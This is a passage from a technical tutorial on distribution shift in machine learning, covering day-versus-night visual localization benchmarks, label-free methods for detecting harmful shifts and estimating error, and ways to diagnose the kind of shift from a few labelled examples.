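None of the three systems used night images of these sites to build its map. For the two matching systems, the failure rate rises more than tenfold from day to night, from 4.6% to 50.4% for one and from 2.1% to 25.2% for the other. Most of the night failures are large errors. Two-thirds of the night queries that ImLoc misses at the strict threshold, and three-quarters of those that SuperPoint with LightGlue misses, also fall outside the looser threshold of 1 m and 10 degrees.

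These figures probably overstate the effect of light a little. Wang and colleagues split one pool of day images into map and queries, so a day query often has map images from nearly the same path, which they suggest is one reason for the high day scores. The night walks did not follow the day walks exactly, so night queries differ from the map in viewpoint as well as light. A separate daytime walk would be a better source test because its viewpoints would also differ from the map's.

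The loss also depends on how the night images were taken. R-SCoRe, which nearly always fails at night in Oxford, placed 64.3% of the Aachen night queries within 0.25 m and 2 degrees after training on day images only, against 74.8% by day. The Aachen night queries are phone photographs brightened by combining exposures, while the Oxford images are video frames from glasses on a moving head. A developer who had tested R-SCoRe only on Aachen would have greatly overestimated its accuracy at night in Oxford.

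### Why the designs lose different amounts

R-SCoRe's network maps image features to locations and is trained only on day images of one site. If a night feature lies outside the support of those examples, the output is arbitrary. A matcher has an easier task because a night feature only has to resemble its daytime counterpart more than it resembles the other candidates, and the matcher can learn this comparison from images of many other sites. LightGlue, for example, was trained on artificially warped images and then on internet photographs of landmarks.

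An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the features matter more than the regression. They trained R-SCoRe with three pretrained feature extractors on a floor of the department store where the training images are dim and the queries brightly lit. The share of queries localized to within 10 cm and 1 degree was 14.1% with the extractor of an earlier regression system, 29.4% with LoFTR and 57.7% with DeDoDe, which had learned from internet photographs. On a floor where the light changed little, all three scored between 68% and 73%, so a test under constant light would not have revealed the difference.

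In the matching systems, part of the loss occurs before matching starts. If retrieval returns images of the wrong building, there are no correct matches to find. Wang and colleagues ran RoMa inside HLoc with several retrieval networks, and then with the 20 map images that were actually nearest. The table gives five-site averages for night queries at the strict threshold, computed from the published site scores.

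| Matcher | NetVLAD retrieval (older) | MegaLoc retrieval (newer) | Truly nearest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with LightGlue | 38.4% | 49.8% | not tested |
| RoMa | 45.9% | 63.7% (Wang) or 70.6% (Jiang) | 71.2% |
| LoMa-G | 46.8% | not tested | not tested |

Wang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That fits the results at the Bodleian Library, where RoMa's share rises from 25% with NetVLAD to 81% with the truly nearest images. At Keble College it reaches only 41.5% even with the truly nearest images, so most of the error there comes from something else. The two research groups' figures for RoMa with MegaLoc differ by seven points, so comparisons between rows from different papers should allow for a difference of that size.

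The last row comes from *LoMa* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2026), which kept the existing DeDoDe and LightGlue designs but trained them on 17 datasets instead of the usual one or two. In the paper's own table, LoMa-G places 58.9% of the night queries at the median site, and SuperPoint with LightGlue places 43.4%. These are medians obtained with NetVLAD, so they are not comparable with ImLoc's averages, which were obtained with MegaLoc. Under the same conditions, LoMa-G about matches RoMa, although it compares only selected spots rather than every pixel. On a separate set of hard image pairs, replacing the usual training data with the full mixture raised the accuracy of the smaller LoMa-B from 42.0 to 51.1 points, while later enlarging the network added only 1.4 points.

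### How the loss grows as the light fades

A day set and a night set measure accuracy at only two light levels. Suomela, Kalliola and colleagues tested more levels in a driving simulator in *Benchmarking Visual Localization for Autonomous Navigation* (2022). They mapped a small town at midday, then halved both the sun's intensity and its height ten times. At each step they measured localisation accuracy on a fixed drive. They also counted crashes per kilometre when a simulated car steered by the location estimates, which a Kalman filter combined with wheel odometry. The table compares SuperPoint with SIFT, a hand-designed feature method from 1999, both with NetVLAD retrieval.

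| Sun intensity relative to the map | SuperPoint within 0.25 m and 2° | SIFT within 0.25 m and 2° | SuperPoint, crashes per km | SIFT, crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97.4% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 99.7% | 84.4% | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 1/16 | 99.8% | 87.2% | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| 1/64 | 94.4% | 73.2% | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| 1/256 | 86.2% | 21.9% | 1.8 | 32.5 |
| 1/1024 | 56.4% | 5.8% | 12.3 | 19.9 |

Accuracy does not fall in proportion to the light. SuperPoint loses almost nothing over the first four halvings, and SIFT drops by 51 points between the sixth and the eighth. A developer who tests at dusk and extends the line into the night will be too optimistic. (SuperPoint also had the better matcher in this experiment, so the features do not account for the whole gap.)

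The crash figures show that a bad camera can be worse than none, which accuracy alone would not reveal. With wheel odometry and no camera, the car crashed 17.9 times per kilometre. With SIFT at 1/256 of the light, it crashed nearly twice as often, but in deeper darkness the rate fell again. The filter discards any visual estimate more than 20 m from its own. In near-total darkness, most SIFT estimates are far enough off that the filter rejects them, and the car falls back on wheel odometry. At 1/256 of the light, many are wrong by less than 20 m, and the filter accepts them, producing a false but possible track like the one in the corridor. In this town, a method had to place about 60% of the images within 0.25 m and 2 degrees before it improved on wheel odometry alone. Suomela and colleagues warn that simulated images are easier than real ones, so the levels themselves do not carry over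 to a real street.

### Unfamiliar images and uninformative ones

A night image can defeat an estimator because nothing like it was in the training data, which more data can repair, or because the information is gone, as with glare. Let R*_P and R*_Q be the lowest attainable risks on source and target. The cost of the shift then splits exactly:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [(R_Q(f) − R*_Q) − (R_P(f) − R*_P)] + [R*_Q − R*_P]

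The first bracket is the growth in excess risk from unfamiliarity, and the second is the growth in unavoidable error from missing information.

Both appear in the corridor example when the brightness sensor again has noise of 0.2 units. The rule 10 − x has a risk of 0.04 square metres by day and 13.37 under the dimmed lamp of case B. The correct rule for that lamp, 10 − 2x, doubles the noise along with the signal, so its risk is 0.16. Relearning can therefore remove 13.21 of the 13.33 increase, but the other 0.12 remains.

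If the lamp instead dims to a fiftieth of its brightness, readings along the whole corridor span only 0.2 units, as much as the noise, so the robot can learn almost nothing about its position from one reading. No number of labelled examples will fix this. Averaging 100 readings would cut the typical error to about 1 m, but the robot would have to stand still while taking them, as a camera does during a long exposure.

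Nobody knows R*_Q for real images, but the results of other systems put a limit on it. If any system finds the right pose from an image and the day map, they contained enough information to find it. ImLoc and R-SCoRe started from the same day images, but ImLoc places 74.8% of the Oxford night queries and R-SCoRe places 2.7%. So R-SCoRe failed on at least 72% of the queries despite having enough information. By the same argument, SuperPoint with LightGlue failed avoidably on at least 25% of them.

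Nobody yet knows whether ImLoc misses the quarter it does because night images are unfamiliar or because they lack information. To separate the two, one could map the sites from some of the night walks and test on the others, keeping the retrieval network and the number of map images the same. Any accuracy this regains was lost to unfamiliarity. The remaining gap between night queries on a night map and day queries on a day map is only an upper limit on the loss from missing information, because the matcher may also have been trained on few dark images. Ruling this out would also require retraining it on night pairs. Wang and colleagues used every night image as a query, so their results do not include this comparison, though their dataset would allow it.

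A night image can also keep only part of the information needed to place the camera. At Keble College, RoMa with the truly nearest map images places 41.5% of the night queries within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, but 71.0% within 1 m and 10 degrees. Many of those queries contain enough detail to find the right part of the college, but perhaps too little to place the camera to within centimetres. Blur has a similar effect. *SSMB* (2026), a method that learns to find features in blurred images, placed 31.6% of the Aachen night queries within the tightest threshold after its developers had added motion blur to both the queries and the map. LoFTR, a dense matcher without that training, placed 21.4%.

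Several images together may supply information that a single image lacks. On RobotCar at night, Toft and colleagues located whole sequences of images together, which raised the share located within 5 m and 10 degrees from 4.3% to 43.1%. That result relied on exact knowledge of how the car had moved between images. When they estimated the motion from the cameras, the share was 22.9%.

### Repairs for changed light

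One repair is to change the image before localising it. Clement and Kelly trained a network to redraw images as they would look under a fixed reference light, and applied it to both the map image and the query. The network learned from pairs of images taken from exactly the same pose under two kinds of light. They knew of no real dataset with such pairs over long routes, so they used computer-generated scenes. The method improved tracking and relocalisation in those scenes, but they describe their tests of transfer to real images as preliminary.

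*Night-to-day translation* pursues the same aim without matched pairs. A network learns to make night images look like day from separate collections of day and night images. The network can invent plausible windows where the night image is black, and a matcher may then match them. Both kinds of network compute their output from the image alone, so they can make the image more familiar but cannot add information about where the camera was.

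Developers can also add night images to the features' training data, and these images need not come from the site where the features will be used. In *RIPE++* (2026), day/night pairs from Tokyo replaced 20% of a feature detector's training data. The detector's night results on Aachen clearly improved, but its day results got slightly worse, presumably because fewer day pairs remained. Developers can go further and fine-tune on images from the site itself.

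Finally, one can add night images of the site to the map, so that a night query can be matched to images taken in similar light. This is easiest with a map like ImLoc's, which accepts new images without rebuilding the 3D model, while a scene coordinate network needs further training. Both need the poses of the night images, which the usual software is least reliable at estimating. With the Aria glasses, this problem was avoided by using motion sensors and linking recordings made from daylight through dusk into the night, so that no single step had to match full day with full dark.

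## Detecting a shift and estimating its damage without labels

Labelling target examples is expensive, as it was for the hand-marked night photographs of Aachen, but collecting unlabelled ones costs almost nothing. A developer can use unlabelled images to test whether the inputs have changed, and the test is reliable with enough images. However, no method can determine from these images whether the error has risen without an assumption about p(y|x).

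### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A *two-sample test* measures how much a batch of source observations differs from a batch of target observations. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce between two batches from the same distribution. The developer chooses the *false-alarm rate* α, the probability of an alarm when the distribution has not changed, and often sets it to 5%.

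The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to detect a shift in a single number, such as a brightness reading. For every value z, it compares the share of source readings below z with the share of target readings below z, and takes the largest gap, D. With many source readings and m target readings, the threshold on D for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36/√m.

In case B, with the dimmed lamp, a tenth of the day readings and all of the night readings lie below 5, so D is 0.9. The threshold for ten night readings is 0.43, so ten are more than enough to detect the shift. In case A, where the robot works at the other end of the corridor under the full lamp, nine-tenths of the night readings lie below 5, so D is 0.8, and ten readings are nearly always enough. Only the shift in case B is harmful, but the test gives similar results in both cases because it depends only on p(x).

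The test can detect smaller shifts in larger batches, because its threshold falls from 0.14 at m = 100 to 0.014 at m = 10,000. With a small batch it misses substantial shifts, and with a very large one it flags differences too small to matter.

The stated false-alarm rate holds for one test on independent readings. A developer who tests a new batch every hour at 5% should expect more than one false alarm a day. Successive sensor readings are also rarely independent. If the robot stands 2 m from the undimmed lamp for 100 readings, all of them are about 8, D is 0.64, and the alarm sounds even though nothing has changed.

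*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for detectors that use delayed labels. When the thresholds were set on shuffled data, false-alarm rates on two data streams in their original order were between 68% and 99%, instead of the intended 5%. Part of the excess came from dependence between neighbouring examples, and the rest came from real drift in the streams. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the corruption they were meant to find.

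### Images and the domain classifier

An image contains thousands of numbers, and tests on that many numbers at once are weak, so researchers usually reduce each image to a few numbers first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of doing this on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. It simulated ten shifts, including added noise, rotation and zoom, adversarial changes, and the removal of examples of one class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the target images, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

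The best reduction was the output of the classifier already in use, which gives ten class probabilities for each image. The developer runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability and raises an alarm if any p-value is below α/10. Dividing by ten is the *Bonferroni correction*. Without it, ten independent tests at 5% would give a false alarm 40% of the time.

Another way to detect a shift is to train a *domain classifier*, which tries to tell source images from target images. The developer labels every source image 0 and every target image 1, trains the classifier on half of each set, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat guessing, so with equal numbers of each the accuracy should be near 50%. Guessing gets 59 or more of 100 held-out images right less than 5% of the time, so 59 correct answers are enough for an alarm.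 In the corridor, the rule "a reading below 5 comes from the night" is right 90% of the time in case A and 95% in case B.

The table shows how often each method detected the simulated shifts.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

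The domain classifier does badly with small batches because it uses half of its data for training. With ten images each from the source and the target, only ten remain for the test, and it has to classify nine of them correctly to detect a shift. But it also identifies the images that look least like the source, which helps in finding the cause.

The strength of a shift affects detection as much as batch size does. Tests on the classifier's outputs caught 54% of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to catch 54% of the small ones. Any method that reduces images to a few numbers can also hide a shift completely, because many different images map to the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues considered this unlikely unless somebody causes it deliberately.

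### Estimating the error from confidence

If the classifier's confidence were calibrated on the target, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Under shift it usually isn't, because confidence falls by less than accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), a method that does not rely on calibration on the target.

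Average thresholded confidence (ATC) gives each held-out source example a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and finds the threshold t for which the share of examples scoring below t equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. It then estimates the target error as the share of target examples that score below t. Suppose the classifier's error rate on the source examples is 10%, and 10% of those examples have a confidence below 0.62, so t = 0.62. If 25% of the target examples fall below 0.62, ATC estimates a target error of 25%.

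Some examples below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong, and the method works if these cancel:

estimated error − true error = Q(right, score below t) − Q(wrong, score at least t)

ATC chooses t to make the two terms equal on the source and assumes that they stay equal on the target. Calibration on the target would not guarantee this equality, and nobody can check the equality without target labels. Garg and colleagues proved that it holds in a simple model where only the strength of a misleading correlation changes, but showed that it fails in the same model if the range of the informative feature shrinks.

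The tests covered many image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. In the middle column, the estimated error is the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
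| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17 (broad classes of living things), subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC is clearly the best of the three, but its estimates are off by 11 points when the classes contain subtypes absent from training, and by 18 points on a similar dataset of non-living things. So it is least reliable on really new inputs, where developers need it most.

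Later comparisons also found large errors. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimates of class-level sensitivity and precision, rather than overall accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10 with synthetic shift, the average error was 40 points for raw confidence, 22 after temperature scaling and 17 for ATC. Using a separate threshold for each class cut ATC's error to 8.5. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the true error. A method that used optimal transport to compare the whole set of outputs with the training labels did much better. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that most methods it compared did noticeably worse on natural shifts than on synthetic ones.

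Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that estimates of performance under shift go wrong partly because they rely only on the outputs of the model under test, whose biases the shift amplifies. They compare that model's predictions with a reference that blends in a foundation model's predictions, and report consistent improvements. The foundation model adds information from outside the source data, as the odometer does for the robot, but it helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model under test.

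### Disagreement between models that fit the source equally well

Ensemble members disagree on inputs where the source data don't determine the answer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a three-step monitor that uses this disagreement to raise an alarm.

1. **Train.** The developer trains a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set. The average over this distribution gives the prediction that users see.
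2. **Calibrate.** From held-out source data, the program draws m inputs without their labels. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the last layer and notes the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main prediction. It repeats this 1,000 times, which shows how large the highest disagreement normally is.
3. **Deploy.** The program computes the same number for m target inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches the 90th percentile of the calibration values.

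The monitor needs no training data once it is in use, which matters for hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device. The next table gives its detection rates on three datasets where accuracy is known to fall. The heart-disease data come from new hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from another hospital. Detectron is an earlier method that trains new networks to disagree on each target batch.

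| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 patients | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

With 200 examples, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on each of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, the domain classifier raised an alarm for only 4% of the 50-image batches, which is below its permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs look almost exactly like the originals, but the image classifier makes more mistakes on them.

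D3M's figures are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shifts in question, which a developer cannot do before the shift happens. They also counted only training runs that kept the false-alarm rate below 10% on source data, which a developer can do. Results still varied widely across these runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on 50 heart patients.

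The guarantees assume that the rule linking x to y has not changed. If the true rule is also among the candidate models, a rise in error always comes with a rise in disagreement, because the true rule fits the source and disagrees with f wherever f is wrong. An alarm, however, does not imply a rise in error. Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma for inferring a rise in error from a rise in disagreement, but it requires the disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a small error on the source, and κ is a limit on the *total variation distance* between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement can rise by at most κ, and the lemma's condition can't hold when there is any shift. An alarm from D3M means that the source data do not determine the answers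 on the new inputs, and the estimator may still be getting them right.

In the corridor, a disagreement monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real error. If the robot works at night in the far half, which it never entered by day, flexible models disagree there and the monitor raises an alarm, even though f(x) = 10 − x is still correct under the full lamp. In case B, the models all agree, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the robot's estimate is metres off.

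### Watching the predicted error over time

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from x. These predictions can be poor as long as they separate large errors from small ones. The developer uses labelled source data to pick two thresholds. An error counts as high if it exceeds the first, q, and the program flags an observation if its predicted error exceeds the second. The thresholds should catch as many high errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

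In use, the program tracks the share of observations that it flags. Every high-error observation is either flagged or missed, so

share of high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

Computing the last term requires labels, so the method substitutes its source value, assuming that the term is, on average over time, no larger than on the source. The program raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit for the right-hand side exceeds an upper limit for the source by a chosen tolerance. The lower limit comes from a *confidence sequence*, which is valid at all times at once, so the program can check after every observation without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

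Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, though it usually failed by less than one percentage point. On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with models trained in one state and used in others, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On batches of 3,000 health-survey records, it detected 63%, again with 2% of its alarms false. Detectron, tested on the same batches, detected 98%, but 60% of its alarms were false.

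This approach suits shifts toward inputs on which the estimator is already known to do badly. In one experiment, a classifier of face photographs did badly on men with blond hair, who were rare in the source, and the second model learned this from labelled examples before such men became common. The second model could likewise learn from daytime examples that the crude two-value brightness sensor made larger errors on dim readings, which were rare by day and common at night. In Case B, the second model has no errors to learn from, because f makes none by day.

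One can also combine an input test with an error signal. For models that make predictions from tables of data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) raises an alarm only if the input test detects a shift and the model's confidence drops. This increased the share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The confidence condition can only remove alarms, so it cannot catch a harmful shift that the input test misses.

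### Why no method can do without assumptions

All these methods use n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs. Suppose two worlds have the same source distribution P and the same target input distribution q(x), but different p(y|x) on the target. The estimator is still accurate on the target in world 1 but not in world 2.

The source examples and target inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, since neither depends on the target's p(y|x). Anything a method computes from them therefore has the same distribution too, even if the method uses random numbers. It raises an alarm with the same probability a in both worlds, so its detection rate in world 2 equals its false-alarm rate in world 1. A method that rarely gives false alarms must therefore miss nearly all the harm.

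The same reasoning limits estimates of the error. Let R₁ and R₂ be the true target risks in the two worlds. Any estimate R̂ satisfies

|R̂ − R₁| + |R̂ − R₂| ≥ |R₁ − R₂|

so in at least one of the worlds its average error is at least half the distance between R₁ and R₂. More data, or a better network, cannot change this.

The corridor has such a pair of worlds. In world 2, the lamp is dimmed as in case B, and the robot moves as it does by day. Nine-tenths of the night readings lie between 2.5 and 5, and the rest are lower. In world 1, the lamp is at full strength, but the robot spends nine-tenths of its time between 5 m and 7.5 m from it and the rest further away, which gives exactly the same readings. The risk is 0 in world 1 and 13.3 square metres in world 2, so every label-free estimate is off by at least 6.7 square metres in one of them.

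In both of these worlds, a test would detect the change in the readings. Suppose instead that somebody moves the lamp to the other end of the corridor, and the robot's work moves with it. The readings keep the same distribution, so an input test detects this change no more often than it gives false alarms. But the robot now mistakes each position for its mirror image, and its typical error is 5.8 m.

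Garg and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined if and only if the source distribution and the target inputs leave only one possible p(y|x). If two remain possible, some classifier has a higher error rate under one than under the other. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a related result for models that rank shares, using similar reasoning. If p(y|x) changes but the distribution of inputs does not, no combination of the model's error predictions detects the change better than chance.

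Two standard assumptions can lead to very different estimates of the error rate. The noisy two-value sensor is wrong one time in five, and an estimator that always predicts "near" makes the best guess by day. At night, the share of dim readings rises from 26% to 74%. If this is covariate shift, p(y|x) has stayed the same, and the robot is in the far half 23% of the time, which is also the estimator's error rate. If it is label shift, both figures are 90%. We cannot tell from the readings which assumption is right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free estimates commonly assume covariate shift.

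### What to do with an alarm

Input tests often detect shifts that don't reduce a model's accuracy. *Failing Loudly* reports that its tests detected a shift between photographs of objects taken from the front half-circle of angles and those taken from the back half, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's training and test sets, where the sixes lean slightly differently. In data on more than 200,000 hospital patients, Nguyen and colleagues found that tests based on distances between distributions heavily flagged changes between consecutive half-years, although the accuracy of a model predicting deaths within 14 days hardly fell.

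An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Repeating the test on a fresh batch from a different time rules out chance, and some of the dependence between neighbouring readings, as the cause. The images that the domain classifier scores as most distinctive may then reveal a simple fault, such as a dirty lens or a file in the wrong format, which someone can fix without retraining. If they show a real change in conditions, estimates from ATC or a disagreement monitor can help decide which alarms to investigate first. A low estimate is no reason to dismiss an alarm, because it is low in both worlds.

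The next step is to label some target examples, chosen at random if the aim is to measure the error rate. If the estimator gets 20 random examples all right, its error rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. In their experiments, this required far fewer labels than labelling every image, but it measures accuracy on the examples least like the training data, so it can make a mild shift look worse than it is. Until the labels arrive, a system that can do harm should rely less on the estimator, for example by slowing down or falling back on another sensor.

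A moved lamp sets off no alarm, so some labelling has to happen on a schedule even when no alarm goes off. A little can be enough. If the sensor reads 4 at night, a single tape measurement of the distance to the lamp shows whether the lamp is at full brightness (6 m) or dimmed (2 m).

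## Using a few labelled examples to find out which kind of shift it is

One tape measurement can show whether the robot has moved or the lamp has dimmed. If the robot has moved, it can keep its daytime rule. If the lamp has dimmed, every daytime example pairs a reading with the wrong position for the night, so the developer needs labels from the night or knowledge of the lamp. In less extreme cases the source examples are still useful, but how to use them depends on the kind of shift.

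### The same sensor, a different best estimate

Take case A again, where the robot works at the other end under an unchanged lamp, but add noise. The position that a reading implies is now off by 1 m (one standard deviation). The robot's positions are spread around 5 m by day and around 8 m at night, with a standard deviation of 2 m each time. (Assume normal distributions and ignore the ends of the corridor.)

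A reading of 4 implies 6 m. The best estimate also takes into account μ, the robot's average position, and weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance:

best estimate = (6/1² + μ/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × μ

This gives 5.8 m by day and 6.4 m at night. As with the noisy two-value sensor, this label shift also changes p(y|x). The best night rule gives an estimate 0.6 m higher than the day rule at every reading, and a robot that keeps using the day rule at night has a typical error of 1.08 m instead of 0.89 m. With sensor noise of 0.2 m, the two rules would differ by 3 cm, and a developer could safely treat the change as covariate shift.

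At 1 m of noise, that mistake would be permanent. Correcting for covariate shift gives more weight to day examples whose *readings* are common at night. But the day positions that go with a reading of 4 still average 5.8 m, so the estimator stays 0.6 m off however many examples it gets. Giving more weight to day examples whose *positions* are common at night yields the correct 6.4 m. In *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, Gogolashvili (2022) proves that, for a standard regression method, the wrong weights make the estimator settle on the wrong function, and more data does not remove the bias.

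### Is a change of light a covariate shift?

A change of light alters p(x|y), because the same place now produces different images. People who call this covariate shift often don't consider whether p(y|x) changes too. When they do give an argument, it is that the change in the images doesn't change the right answer. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) argues that black borders and similar changes to images "rarely change the ground truth label", so covariate shift should hold at least approximately.

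In that argument, a single scene keeps the same y but has a new x after the change. Covariate shift instead requires that the same x goes with the same y before and after. Dimming the lamp also leaves the robot where it is, but it changes which position a given reading implies.

Suppose that day and night images never coincide and that each still identifies its place. One can then call this covariate shift, with p(y|x) unchanged, but only because there is no shared image on which day and night could disagree. This does not guarantee that the estimator will work on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a construction in which covariate shift holds and the two input distributions are close by a standard measure, yet the best source classifier fails completely on the target. The name "covariate shift" also suggests the wrong repair, which is to reweight the source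 examples. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains covariate shift as biased sampling, in which the source contains observations in the wrong proportions, but changing the proportions of a set of daytime photographs cannot add night images to it.

If the same observation can come from different places by day and at night, the change of light is a conditional shift, as in Case B. This could happen to a camera in a corridor with a window at the east end and a lamp at the west end. In a coarse image, a bright patch straight ahead means "facing east" by day and "facing west" at night. A sharper image would remove the conflict by showing whether the patch is a window or a lamp. Whether the shift is conditional therefore depends on the estimator's input as well as on the light.

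Case B has a missing variable of this sort too. Let a be the lamp's power as a fraction of full power. Then x = a(10 − y), so y = 10 − x/a. An estimator that receives both x and a can use this one rule day and night, which turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift. But the daytime examples all have a = 1, so a learning program can't learn the effect of a from them. Somebody has to vary the lamp's power while collecting data, or derive the rule from physics.

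### Comparing errors at the same reading

To see whether p(y|x) has changed, the developer compares errors at matched values of x:

1. Divide the readings that occur in both source and target into a few bands.
2. Pick target cases at random within every band and label them.
3. In each band, compare the estimator's errors on these cases with its errors on held-out source examples.

If the errors match in every band, there is no sign that the relation between x and y has changed, and any rise in the average error comes from a change in how often each reading occurs. If they don't match, their pattern can help identify the cause. The table gives the error of the daytime rule, f(x) − y, in the noiseless corridor after each of four changes.

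| Change at night | Error at a reading of 2 | Error at a reading of 4 | Error at a reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works at the other end | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Lamp dims to half power | +2 m | +4 m | +5 m |
| Sensor fault subtracts 2 units | +2 m | +2 m | +2 m |
| Lamp moves to the other end | +6 m | +2 m | 0 m |

No single column separates all four rows. A developer who labels only one case, at a reading of 5, would conclude that a moved lamp had changed nothing. Labels at readings of 2 and 4 together separate all four rows, which is why it helps to spread labels over the input range.

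Comparing readings at matched *positions* tests the observation model instead. In the noisy version of case A, this comparison finds no difference, while positions at matched readings differ by 0.6 m, and together these results indicate label shift. In case B, both comparisons find a difference. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) formalizes these comparisons with separate tests for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x).

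The two comparisons need differently chosen examples. Choosing cases by their reading preserves p(y|x) but distorts p(x|y), while choosing them by position preserves p(x|y) but distorts p(y|x). The best way to test the sensor is therefore to drive the robot to marked positions. The equivalent for a camera is to photograph the site from the same surveyed points by day and at night, which also removes the difference in viewpoint that complicated the Oxford results. Suppose the estimator is right by day and wrong at night at five of ten such points, and never the reverse. If light made no difference, the probability that all five changes would go that way is 1 in 32.

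### Splitting an accuracy drop

Two photographs never match pixel for pixel, and most estimators have too many inputs to divide into bands. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the comparison with weights instead. Write r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the estimator's average loss at x under source and target. These are comparable only where both distributions produce x, so the method introduces a *shared distribution* S, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). It is high where both p and q are high. The rise in risk then splits exactly into three parts:

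R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

The first part grows when hard inputs that also occur in the source become more common. The second part comes from a change in the relation between x and y. The third part is large if the estimator does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

The crude two-value sensor reads bright 90% of the time by day and 10% at night, so S gives each reading a probability of one half. By day the average loss is 1 on bright readings and 5 on dim ones. Suppose labelled night examples show average losses of 2 on bright readings and 7 on dim ones. The risk then rises from 1.4 by day to 6.5 at night, and the three parts of the increase are 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0.

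We can't draw examples from S, but we can approximate it by using a domain classifier to weight the source and target examples. With equal numbers of each, we weight every source loss by the classifier's probability that the example came from the target, and every target loss by the probability that it came from the source. Examples that are hard to classify as source or target therefore count most.

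Cai and colleagues tested the method on the task of predicting who has a job from US census data, in cases where they had built in the cause themselves. The parts are in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors of about one point or less.

| Source and target | Hard inputs more common | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Repair, and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Adding education, 61% to 70% |
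| People up to 25 only, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collecting data on all ages, 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweighting the source, 69% to 80% |

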